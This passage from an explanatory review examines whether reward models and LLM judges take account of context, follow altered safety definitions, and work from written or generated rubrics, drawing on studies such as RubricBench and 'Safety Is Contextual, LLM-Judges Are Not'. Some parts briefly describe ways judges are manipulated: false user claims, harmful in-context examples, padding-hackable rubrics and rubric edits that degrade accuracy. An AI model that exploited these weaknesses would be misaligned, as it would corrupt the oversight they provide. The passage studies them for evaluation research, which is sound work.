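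The models did use the examples. On one dataset, adding them raised accuracy during training from 48.44% to 97.06%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on other clues in the examples, such as which questions the user had asked, rather than which answers the user had liked. If so, a personalised reward model might identify a manager who often writes to grieving staff but fail to detect that this manager prefers gentle drafts. Rewording the input didn't help.

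It isn't clear why Hong and colleagues' models responded so much more to reversed labels than the other group's did. Harm and honesty may be easier to recognise from examples than one person's taste, and the two groups also trained their models differently.

Wang and colleagues propose writing each comparison into a small part of the network's weights. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v a direction derived from the scoring layer, and η a step size. Each comparison changes the weights W as follows:

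W_new = W_old + η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

When the network later scores a response with representation k, the change adds η × ((k⁺ − k⁻) · k) × v to that layer's output. The direction of this shift depends on whether the response is more like the chosen example or the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the shift, so the layer's output depends on which example was labeled as chosen. The method improved accuracy over earlier ones by up to 5.85 percentage points.

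Labels may also contain too little information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) found that small networks that learned only from people's choices did well on familiar kinds of preference and much worse on unfamiliar ones. It proposes adding the time each person took to choose. The experiments used a simplified network and a 124-million-parameter model on synthetic data, so the problem may be milder in larger reward models.

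### Uneven use of the prompt

All of these methods depend on the scorer using the context it receives. The earlier test with mathematics problems showed that a reward model could choose good solutions almost as well without the question as with it. Xu and colleagues also gave reward models the wrong question. Without a reward model, a language model with 1 billion parameters solved 24.8% of the problems on average across four tests. When a reward model chose the best of eight solutions, the figure rose to 35.2% if it saw the right question and 32.2% if it saw no question. The figure fell to 24.0% if it saw a question from another problem.

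Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models give more weight to a solution's internal coherence than to its fit to the question. The role of coherence is well supported, since about 70% of the gain remained when the question was removed. But supplying the wrong question eliminated the whole gain, so the reward model was clearly comparing the solution with whatever question it received. For developers, this means that the wrong context can do more damage than no context. The damage was smaller with a stronger language model and a different reward model, where the wrong question reduced the average only from 66.5% to 65.4%.

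Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made a similar swap with general requests. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four random wrong ones. Six open reward models scored the right pairing highest 88 to 99% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. They also removed every turn before the last request in conversations. This moved scores by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across seventeen models, so the models do respond to earlier turns, which is where the manager mentions the bereavement.

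The researchers also measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. If two responses to one prompt score 7 and 8, and two responses to another score 2 and 3, nearly all the variation is between prompts. On one dataset, human helpfulness ratings had almost no between-prompt variation, but it made up 34 to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores. The share was still 44 to 59% when every response appeared under the same generic instruction, so much of this variation didn't come from reading the prompt. Something in the responses themselves, perhaps their topic or form, raised or lowered the scores for all the responses to a prompt. Two recent judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 46% and 50%. They gave only a rating, with no written reasoning, so this doesn't show whether reasoning would help.

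None of these tests measures flattening directly. A reward model can give feedback on a sales report a lower score when the question was about cooking, yet still rank two drafts the same way when a bereavement should reverse their order. If removing the earlier turn shifts both drafts' scores equally, their ranking doesn't change. The tests show that reward models respond to large mismatches. To learn whether they respond to the facts that matter, developers need pairs like those in RPR, in which only the context changes and the right answer changes with it.

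A scalar model can keep the context if its training made the context necessary, as CARM's did. Simply adding context to the input of an ordinary reward model helps by an amount that is hard to predict, so the results so far don't show that every scorer given the right context will keep it.

### Deciding which context to supply

Even if scorers used every relevant fact, someone would still have to decide which facts to supply. Pitis and colleagues tried to automate this for 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where nobody had recorded the users' circumstances. GPT-4 Turbo read each prompt and its two responses and wrote a plausible context. With these contexts, CARM's agreement with the users rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 Turbo also saw which response the user had preferred, agreement rose to 90.9%. A context written with knowledge of the answer can leak the answer, so 90.9%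 is optimistic. But the gap suggests that guessing a stranger's circumstances from a prompt is much harder than judging the responses once those circumstances are known.

More context isn't always better, because a true fact may be irrelevant to the request. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether language models apply a remembered preference where it fits and leave it aside where it doesn't. The eight models tested applied the preference in both situations 71.0 to 92.0% of the time. In one case, a model that remembered the user liked pour-over coffee advised skipping the urn coffee on offer and going to another shop later, which ignored a constraint the user had stated. These models were writing answers, not scoring them, but a reward model that made the same mistake would reward assistants for mentioning the bereavement in every later message to the colleague.

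The assistant being trained needs the context too. Suppose developers give the reward model a description of each manager's workplace but leave it out of the assistant's prompt. The reward model may score every draft correctly, favouring the blunt one for some managers and the gentle one for others. But the assistant receives these opposite rewards for identical prompts, so it cannot learn when each draft is right.

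## Do judges change their verdicts when the situation changes?

A judge can receive all the context it needs and still give the verdict it would have given without it. Researchers test for this by changing one part of the judge's input and counting how many verdicts change. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* on 13 language models that judged whether requests to a chatbot were safe. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three models trained specifically to judge safety.

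The researchers measure two properties. Context-sensitivity is how far a judge changes its verdicts when it receives new information about the case, such as the news of the bereavement. Steerability is how far it changes them when it has to apply a different written standard, such as a company rule that feedback must always be plain. Both are shares of all the cases judged:

context-sensitivity = (verdicts that differ once the judge has the information) / (all verdicts)

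steerability = (verdicts that differ under the new standard) / (all verdicts)

A judge that decided by coin toss would change about half its verdicts, so a high share of changed verdicts isn't good in itself. So the researchers also compared the verdicts with human labels.

### Priors and evidence

Alloula and colleagues describe judging as two steps. The judge works out what a request is about and how serious it is, then applies the standard to that reading. Each step starts from a prior, the conclusion the judge would reach from its training alone. New information can change the reading and a new standard can change the verdict, but a stronger prior makes either change smaller.

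Bayes's rule puts this idea into a formula:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × strength of the evidence

Suppose a judge's training makes it favour the gentle draft by 50 to 1, and a company rule requiring plain criticism shifts the odds tenfold towards the blunt draft (the figures are invented). The gentle draft still wins by 5 to 1. If training had favoured it by only 2 to 1, the same rule would put the blunt draft ahead by 5 to 1.

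Nobody has shown that language models carry out this calculation. The researchers offer it as an interpretation of their results, and it leads to two testable predictions. Judges should respond more to explanations of unfamiliar terms than of familiar ones, and they should follow a new standard more readily when it is unrelated to what they learned about safety.

### Explaining unfamiliar terms

To test context-sensitivity, human writers produced 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2024, around when many judges' training data ends. They designed each request so that nobody could tell whether it was safe without knowing the new term. Annotators then wrote short notes explaining the terms.

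With the notes, the judges' F1 score rose by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge flags most of the unsafe requests and few of the safe ones.) The gain was 0.09 for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the notes. Some cheaper models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, came close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once they had the notes.

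Similar notes did not consistently help the judges on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which rely on local knowledge. Most of the judges probably knew the local terms already. They kept more than 70% of their verdicts, and changed about half as many as they did on the new slang. In both sets, judges changed their verdicts more often when a request contained words rare in web text.

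These patterns fit the prediction, but word frequency is a crude measure of a judge's knowledge because common words can acquire new meanings. For example, "learn Chinese" is now sports slang for telling a failing player to expect a move to China. No judge changed its verdict on a request containing the phrase when given an explanation of the slang, though this proves little if the verdicts were already right.

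The colleague's bereavement leave changes which draft is right, while the notes explain a request without ever changing its correct label. The leave is also easy to describe in ordinary words. If judges respond mostly to explanations of things they don't know, it may affect their verdicts less than a new slang term would.

### Replacing the standard

The original definition covers five categories, including self-harm, sexual content, and violence and hate. A request is unsafe if it is serious in any category, while neutral information counts as safe. In variant A, any mention of self-harm is safe and any mention of sexual content is unsafe. In variant B, any mention of any category is unsafe, so asking where to find resources on self-harm counts as unsafe.

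The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests to follow these variants, but they changed about 5%. When the researchers left out the definition, accuracy changed by no more than 0.02. The judges had probably been applying standards from their training, which happened to agree with the original definition. A test that measures only agreement with human labels under a conventional definition cannot detect this.

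Earlier work had pointed in the same direction. Alloula and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Evaluator*, in which Murugadoss and colleagues found in 2025 that the best judges did better without task instructions or a rubric. That result is hard to interpret on its own, because the judges' own standards may have suited those tasks well. Alloula and colleagues also cite a study of four judges, some of which did adapt when a strict safety definition was replaced with a lenient one.

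### Why neutral labels point to priors

The judges might have failed to follow the variants because they misread the requests, or because they are bad at applying definitions in general. Alloula and colleagues tested the second possibility by defining a text as unsafe if it mentions a ball sport. Most judges scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless topics, so they can apply an arbitrary definition when safety isn't at stake.

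The researchers then returned to the altered safety definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2. With the new labels, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. The requests, topics and dividing lines were the same, so a judge that had misunderstood them would still have misunderstood them. The new labels removed the association, learned in safety training, between certain topics and the word "unsafe", so the result points to priors rather than misunderstanding.

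The new prompts also had a different layout. For each topic, they stated what belonged in category 1 and category 2, whereas the safety prompts sorted content by severity first. A clearer layout may explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it, because the two formats gave similar accuracy under the original definition.

A judge that changes more verdicts doesn't necessarily change the right ones. The table shows the judges' average accuracy on the multilingual set, calculated so that guessing would score 50%.

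| Definition | Requests, safe/unsafe | Requests, 1/2 | Responses, safe/unsafe | Responses, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Variant A | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Variant B | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Neutral labels restored request accuracy to its original level for variant A, but lowered response accuracy to chance for variant B. Across all the datasets, neutral labels gave higher accuracy in 8 of the 10 comparisons under altered definitions.

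Judges that followed one variant well tended to follow the other well. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability did not reliably correlate with context-sensitivity or with agreement with human labels, so a developer who picks the judge that agrees best with people learns little about whether it will follow the developer's own standard.

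### Finding the fact that matters

The manager's assistant might have months of messages, with the bereavement mentioned in one of them. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can pick out the relevant facts from a long description of a user. Each full profile contains about 200 statements of the user's values, based on the World Values Survey, an international poll, and four statements about style, such as a preference for short or warm answers. The reward model reads the profile, a question and two responses, then has to choose the response that suits the user.

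The best of six models got just under 75% of the choices right when given the full profile. GPT-4.1 got more than 99% right when given only the relevant statements. The gap of over 25 points is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly from the relevant statements alone, and GPT-4.1 was not among the six. Even so, the choice seems easy once the relevant facts have been found, so much of the difficulty must lie in finding them.

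ContextualJudgeBench, another 2025 benchmark, tests how well judges assess responses in light of supplied context. According to Alloula and colleagues, the best judge on it, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% accuracy. Developers have since released stronger models, so neither benchmark's results show what the best current judges can do.

EVALUESTEER tested four general models used as judges and two scalar reward models. Information about values helped the general models more than information about style did, while the scalar models did better on style. The paper also had the models choose between a response in the user's preferred style and one closer to the user's values, without telling them which should count for more. All six models favoured style, by about 33 percentage points on average and by 46.6 for one of the scalar models. A bias towards style remained when the profile contained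 only four statements of each kind. If a profile said that the manager valued candour and liked warm prose, such a model might well choose a warm draft that hid the errors.

The models may also have a prior toward secular values. They preferred responses that expressed secular values when they had no profile, and were 1 to 2% more accurate for users with secular values when they had one.

### Does reasoning make judges more responsive?

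Alloula and colleagues told their judges not to explain their answers, so their results don't show whether the judges would follow the altered definition better if they wrote it out and applied it step by step.

Ghate and colleagues compared verdicts with and without written reasoning. When the task depended on values, reasoning improved GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6% and Qwen2.5 7B's by 2 to 4%. In one example, a user had said that God was not important in their life but also held traditional views about raising children. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini chose a response that affirmed faith. With reasoning, it identified both facts and chose a response that acknowledged secular alternatives. Reasoning did not help Llama 3.1 8B. It did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash either, perhaps because the researchers had limited the length of that model's output.

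Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. They gave small judges a question, the correct answer and a solution, and asked whether the solution was right. Of the 13 judges they tested both with and without reasoning, 8 did better on mathematics when they gave an immediate one-word verdict, and 8 did better on general questions when they reasoned first. The largest improvement from reasoning was on WinoGrande, where the solver has to work out from the rest of a sentence what a pronoun refers to. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6%. This gives some support to the idea that reasoning helps a judge connect one part of the input with another, although these judges had the correct answer and no prior to overcome.

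### Requests that reverse the ranking

Zhou and Li (*RMGAP*, 2026) tested scalar and generative reward models on requests that call for different styles. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying features such as formality and length. A model then rewrote each prompt four times, each time making a different response the most suitable. One prompt asked for a definition of armed robbery. The short, formal response suits a rewrite that asks for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one suits a rewrite that asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

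A reward model that ignored the request would rank the four responses in the same order every time. The top-ranked response would win all 3 of its comparisons for the request it fits, the second would win 2, the third 1 and the last 0. Across the four requests, the model would get 6 of 12 comparisons right, or 50%, and would put the right response first for one request in four.

Zhou and Li also worded each request three ways. The last column of the table shows how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings.

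| Model | Kind | Pairs right | Best of four right | Same order for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | Generative | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one at a time | Generative | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as a verifier | Generative | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |

The scalar model matched a generative model with about thirty times as many parameters, and its rankings were much steadier. The difference in steadiness is partly due to the strict measure, which counts a swap between two responses at the bottom of a ranking as a change even if the same response stays first. A figure of 16.3% therefore doesn't mean that the winner changed in all the other cases. Scoring one response at a time may also have put the generative models at a disadvantage, because a judge that gives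 whole-number scores produces many ties, which count as errors.

Unstable rankings are the opposite fault from flattening. The verdict changes even though the situation hasn't. If a manager makes the same request in different words, for example, the verdict should stay the same.

These results also show that the usual benchmarks are a poor measure of reversals. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which did well on RewardBench and RM-Bench, got only 68.0% of the pairs right here. On this evidence, a scalar output does not make a model worse at following a request. But the generative models tested were general models, not specially trained as reasoning judges. The benchmark also covers only style, and language models wrote both the requests and the responses.

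### Reversing a user's past choices

Wang and colleagues swapped the labels on a user's past choices, and kept only the cases where the user would then clearly prefer the other response. Personalised reward models should therefore have reversed every verdict that had been correct before the swap, but they left most of them unchanged.

The accuracy of these models suggests that they learned too little from the labels to change their verdicts when the labels were swapped, which is a simpler explanation than strong priors. On one dataset, a small model with access to the user's choices picked the right response for new questions only 53.3% of the time. A model that inferred the right answer from those choices in 6.7% of cases and guessed in the rest would score the same, and only about one in eight of its correct verdicts would depend on the user's choices. The others would be lucky guesses,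 and swapping the labels would give the model no reason to change them. The actual model changed 6.8% of its correct verdicts.

Telling the models to pay attention to the labels raised the share of changed verdicts from 6.8% to 9.0% on this dataset but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

With Wang and colleagues' own method, which writes each past choice into the network's weights, 77.8% of correct verdicts changed on average. For a simplified network, they prove that swapping all the labels exactly reverses the effect of the past choices. If M is the gentle draft's lead before the model takes the choices into account, and D is what the choices add, then

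lead with the real choices = M + D

lead with the reversed choices = M − D

The verdict changes only if D is larger than M in absolute value. Suppose the choices add 0.8 points to the gentle draft's lead (D = 0.8). If the draft starts 0.5 ahead (M = 0.5), its lead goes from 1.3 to −0.3 when the labels are swapped, and the blunt draft wins. If it starts 1.0 ahead, its lead goes from 1.8 to 0.2 and it still wins. The starting lead works like a prior, and it may help explain why some verdicts stayed the same even with a method designed to follow the labels.

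All these models were scalar and had at most about a billion parameters, so the test gives no information about large judges that reason.

### Judging people by reputation

Some evidence suggests that judges have taken more of the situation into account as models have improved. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 language models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another. Each description also specified whether the model already considered the recipient good or bad. The model then had to judge whether the person who had helped or refused was good or bad.

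Nearly all the models judged that helping a good recipient is good and refusing to help one is bad. They disagreed about bad recipients. The researchers compare the models' answers with four norms from the theory of cooperation, which differ only in how they judge actions toward bad recipients. The last column shows, for each norm, how much people cooperated (from 0 to 1) in a simulation where everyone judged by that norm and agreed about reputations.

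| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Stern-Judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Image Score loses the context of a situation because it gives the same verdict whoever the recipient is. As versions became newer and larger, most model families moved from it towards Simple Standing and began to excuse a refusal when the recipient had a bad reputation. But Google's Gemma 2 moved towards Shunning as it grew, one version of Llama came close to Stern-Judging, and another mixed Image Score with Shunning. The newest models in the study are from early 2025, so it cannot show whether the trend has continued.

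Nearly all the models also judged people differently depending on the topic of the interaction and on the person's gender and apparent cultural background, which the models could infer from names. Measuring context-sensitivity by counting changed verdicts would include these changes, even though a person's name should not affect the verdict.

The models also responded to instructions. When the researchers told four of them that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards Image Score. This complicates the idea of steerability, because the models followed the instruction by paying less attention to the recipient's reputation.

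This situation is much simpler than the manager's because every description states the relevant fact in a single word, "good" or "bad". The trend therefore shows that newer models give more weight to a prominent fact, but it doesn't show whether they find the important fact among 200 others.

### Context that should not change the verdict

A judge that accepts whatever context it receives can be misled. A user might claim to be a doctor to get dangerous advice, or a draft might include an unsupported claim that the colleague asked for blunt criticism. Hong and colleagues' reward models showed this weakness when they followed examples favouring harmful responses.

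Pires and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulations. The version of Llama closest to Stern-Judging produced the most cooperation when everyone agreed about reputations. It produced almost none when people held private and sometimes conflicting opinions, because a norm that depends on the recipient's reputation works badly when people disagree about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose verdicts were close to Image Score, led to moderate cooperation in both cases.

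Suppose a judge reads a claim that it cannot check and that would reverse the verdict if true. Let q be the probability that the claim is true, and suppose that wrongly accepting it does L times as much harm as wrongly ignoring it. Accepting the claim then does less harm on average only if

q > L / (1 + L)

If the mistake would only give an email the wrong tone, L might be 1, and the judge should accept any claim that is more likely true than not. L might be 99 if the mistake would help someone hurt people, and the judge should then accept only claims that are at least 99% likely to be true. How much a judge should respond to context therefore varies by request, so we can't tell from a single flip rate whether a judge responds the right amount.

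Alloula and colleagues gave judges notes that belonged to other requests, and average accuracy barely fell. But the judges that changed the most verdicts in response to relevant notes also tended to change the most in response to irrelevant ones. Nemotron, a safety judge from Nvidia, changed the most verdicts in every experiment. The researchers did not test notes that were relevant but false, which are harder to dismiss.

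When the correct answer is fixed, a judge's verdict should not change with the situation. Laddha and colleagues tested judges that checked solutions against a known answer. They told the best ones to adopt six personas, such as a strict or a lenient marker, and accuracy varied by at most 0.55%.

Caution is most justified when a judge cannot verify a claim. It is much less justified when the developer wrote the standard and wants the judge to apply it, because there is nothing to verify. Alloula and colleagues suggest that safety judges may resist altered definitions partly by design, to stop users from overriding their rules. A developer whose rules differ from those in the judge's training then meets the same resistance as an attacker.

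## Do written rubrics capture what a situation calls for?

A judge can follow its rubric and still reach the wrong verdict if the rubric leaves out what matters. To measure the rubric's effect, researchers have to keep the judge the same and change only the criteria.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets. Each pair is hard to judge for at least one of three reasons: the request has several requirements, including unstated ones; the worse response is longer, tidier or more confident; or the reasoning behind an answer is faulty. Annotators wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the responses, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria. They included requirements that a request only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

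Each judge chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself from the request, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
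| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Five of the seven judges gained less than 5 points from rubrics they wrote themselves, while human rubrics added another 22 to 28. GPT-4o-mini with human rubrics beat Gemini-3-Pro with its own by 13 points, so on these pairs a good rubric helped more than a much stronger judge. Two judges did worse than guessing without a rubric, presumably because many of the pairs have misleading surface features. The gap between human rubrics and the judges' own may be smaller on ordinary requests.

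People also chose less accurately with generated rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, two annotators chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs.

### What generated rubrics leave out

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves, using two measures:

recall = (human criteria that a generated criterion matches) / (all human criteria)

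hallucination rate = (generated criteria that match no human criterion) / (all generated criteria)

Across five methods of generating rubrics, recall (the share of human criteria that the model's rubric matched) ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%. The hallucination rate (the share of the model's criteria that matched no human one) ranged from 54.1% to 76.2%. For example, if a human rubric has 4 criteria and a model writes 10, of which 3 match 2 of the human ones, recall is 50% and the hallucination rate is 70%, which is typical of the better results. The method with the best recall started from general criteria that people had chosen.

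"Hallucination" is a harsh name for this, because a criterion that the annotators didn't write may still be sensible. A language model did the matching and rejected any criterion much broader than the human-written one. People agreed with its decisions on 79% of a sample, so the figures are approximate.

One request, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires a response to identify the missing rate and ask the user for it instead of guessing. The model-generated rubric follows the wording of the request and checks whether the arithmetic is right under whatever rate the response assumes. A response that assumes 3% and calculates a total therefore scores above one that asks for the rate, even though the situation called for asking.

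The same fault was worst on safety requests, where Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of pairs with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human rubrics. In one case, the generated criteria rewarded a response for supplying every requested detail when it should have refused.

More computation did not help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per request instead of 4, its accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics also made little difference. Sampling more rubrics doesn't help if the model leaves the same criterion, such as the interest rate, out of all of them. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash improved from 75.4% with two human criteria per request to 85.3% with eight.

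### Writing criteria and applying them

Even with human rubrics, the best judges were wrong about 15% of the time. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one response contained only a partial fix, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. A judge can be good at writing criteria without being good at applying them, or the reverse.

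*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) uses a framework called GER-Eval to test separately how well language models write criteria and how well they apply them. Five models wrote criteria for four kinds of task, then scored outputs using their own criteria and human ones. For summaries of biomedical papers, GPT-4o wrote six criteria, and every distinct one matched something in the human rubric. But when it applied the human criteria to the summaries, its scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with people's scores, compared with 0.81 for conversation.

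The judge was also consistent in its mistakes. Using its own criteria, it gave biomedical summaries the same scores 92% of the time whether or not it had seen scored examples. A developer who checked only for consistency would have missed these mistakes.

The models also differ in how they apply each other's criteria. When several models applied criteria written by Llama to conversations, they agreed well, with reliability coefficients of 0.73 to 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement), but on biomedical summaries the coefficients were all below 0.2. The standard a written criterion sets therefore depends on which model applies it.

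GER-Eval's results on how well models write criteria look more favorable than RubricBench's. On its two datasets of conversation and instruction following, 60 to 100% of the models' distinct criteria matched human ones. But GER-Eval tests criteria for a whole kind of task, such as coherence or fluency, while RubricBench tests criteria for one particular request. The models in GER-Eval are also older. Together, the results suggest that models can write criteria for good feedback in general but often miss what this manager's feedback needs.

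### Splitting and filtering the criteria

Generated rubrics can make a judge less accurate than it is with no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with criteria written from the prompt alone.

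On RubricBench, every judge had gained at least slightly from its own rubric. The kind of question may explain the difference. A generic checklist can help a judge look past a misleadingly confident tone, but it can also distract the judge from checking whether a proof is correct. Ties may also contribute, because the judge in this method prefers a response only if its total is strictly higher, and two responses can easily both be clear, relevant and complete.

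Shen and colleagues' fix, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts by showing a language model the prompt and eight sample responses. The model proposes criteria, and if more than two of the samples meet a criterion, it splits that criterion into narrower ones. For the manager's request, "is considerate" might become "acknowledges the leave" and "lets the colleague suggest a date". One filter removes criteria that repeat others, and another removes any that favour responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over responses from GPT-4o. The splitting stops once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

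Longer rubrics help only if the new criteria add information. The researchers prove a limit on how often the total picks the wrong response:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w holds the criteria's weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion points towards the better response, and Σ describes how their errors vary and coincide. The proof assumes that every criterion is right more often than wrong. If m criteria have equal weights, equally strong signals and equally large errors, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the fraction in the formula is m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times as large as for one criterion. Twenty criteria make it 20 times as large if their errors are independent, but only 1.9 times as large if ρ is 0.5, which is less than two independent criteria would. The method therefore weights the criteria so that a cluster of similar ones doesn't dominate the total.

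The table shows accuracy on JudgeBench and on human choices from Chatbot Arena.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, Arena | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

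For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, seeing sample responses accounts for 24 of the 30 points of difference between the second row and the last. Half of the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the rubric writer may have seen some correct answers. On the Arena choices, where taste matters more, rubrics helped only after the splitting and filtering.

The filter that compares a weak model with a strong one works only if the strong model's responses are better. If GPT-4o's drafts all left out the bereavement and a weaker model's draft mentioned it, the filter would discard the criterion that matters most in that situation.

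### Learning criteria from close comparisons

Sun, Li and colleagues (*Support Vector Rubrics*, 2026) think that generated rubrics fail because they describe good responses in general, while a judge needs to know what separates two similar ones. They show a language model a preferred and a rejected response, ask it for criteria that tell the two apart, and add these criteria to a shared bank. For each new prompt, a small network uses the words of the prompt to select criteria from the bank before the judge sees any response.

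The method then calculates how far response A leads response B:

F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + α_M w_M z_M

For criterion i, αᵢ is its relevance to the prompt, wᵢ is its general importance and zᵢ is the judge's comparison of the two responses. If only one response meets the criterion, that response gains one point. The judge's preference on that criterion adds or subtracts a quarter of a point.

Suppose only the gentle draft suits the colleague's circumstances (z = 1.25), and both drafts are easy to act on, but the judge scores the blunt one slightly higher for this (z = −0.25). Let the general weights be 1 for circumstances and 2 for ease of action. If the network uses the prompt to set α to 0.6 for circumstances and 0.4 for ease of action, the gentle draft leads by 0.55. If it sets them to 0.1 and 0.9, the blunt draft leads by 0.325. The total is still a weighted sum, but its weights can change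 with the situation.

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss with F in place of the score gap. After each round, the researchers collect "support pairs", which are pairs the system gets wrong or barely gets right. A language model then writes plausible but inferior responses to the same prompts, and the new comparisons are used to produce new criteria.

On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics, 82.8% with the learned bank and 83.1% with human rubrics. The gap between the learned bank and human rubrics was wider on safety requests, at 83.8% to 92.5%. When Sun and colleagues reproduced the method of Shen and colleagues with the same judge, it scored 57.6%, below the judge's own rubrics, although a rival team's reproduction may not show the method at its best.

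The training data came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the datasets behind RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but the bank could still reflect what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to prefer. If so, the result would be partly due to matching those annotators' preferences and would be weaker for people with different norms.

The result also gives some reason to doubt that every prompt needs a new rubric. Most of the criteria in the bank have to apply to many prompts, so the bank is more likely to contain a general criterion like "suits the reader's circumstances" than a rule about deadlines after bereavement leave. The method can reword a criterion to fit a prompt, but it keeps the criterion's meaning. A well-chosen general criterion may be enough if the judge can work out what it requires for a particular prompt.

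### How rubrics go wrong

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, sort faults in rubrics into nine types. They developed the list from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The examples below are invented for the manager's request.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Nothing explains an evaluative word | "The tone is appropriate" |
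| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact without a reference | "Gives the right sales total", with no total supplied |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | "Is accurate, brief and kind" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers a requirement | Nothing about the missing comparison with last year |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the request | "Opens with the words 'Welcome back'" |
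| Redundant criteria | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Is polite" and "is courteous" |
| Hackability | Padding can earn full marks | "Contains five supportive phrases" |
| Misaligned | The criterion grades a different task | "Advises the colleague on coping with grief" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria outweigh essential ones | 5 points for a greeting and 1 for naming the errors |

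The savings rubric was misaligned and missed a criterion. Faults like these are hard to spot by reading. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and classified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier that used measurements of each rubric, such as how many simulated experts called a criterion essential, identified the fault 75.0% of the time. But it could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which a developer would not have.

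Editing a rubric can also change a judge's decisions even when the criteria stay the same. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) calls this rubric-induced preference drift. It describes natural-looking edits that preserve the criteria and the judge's benchmark performance but reduce its accuracy in a target domain by up to 27.9%.

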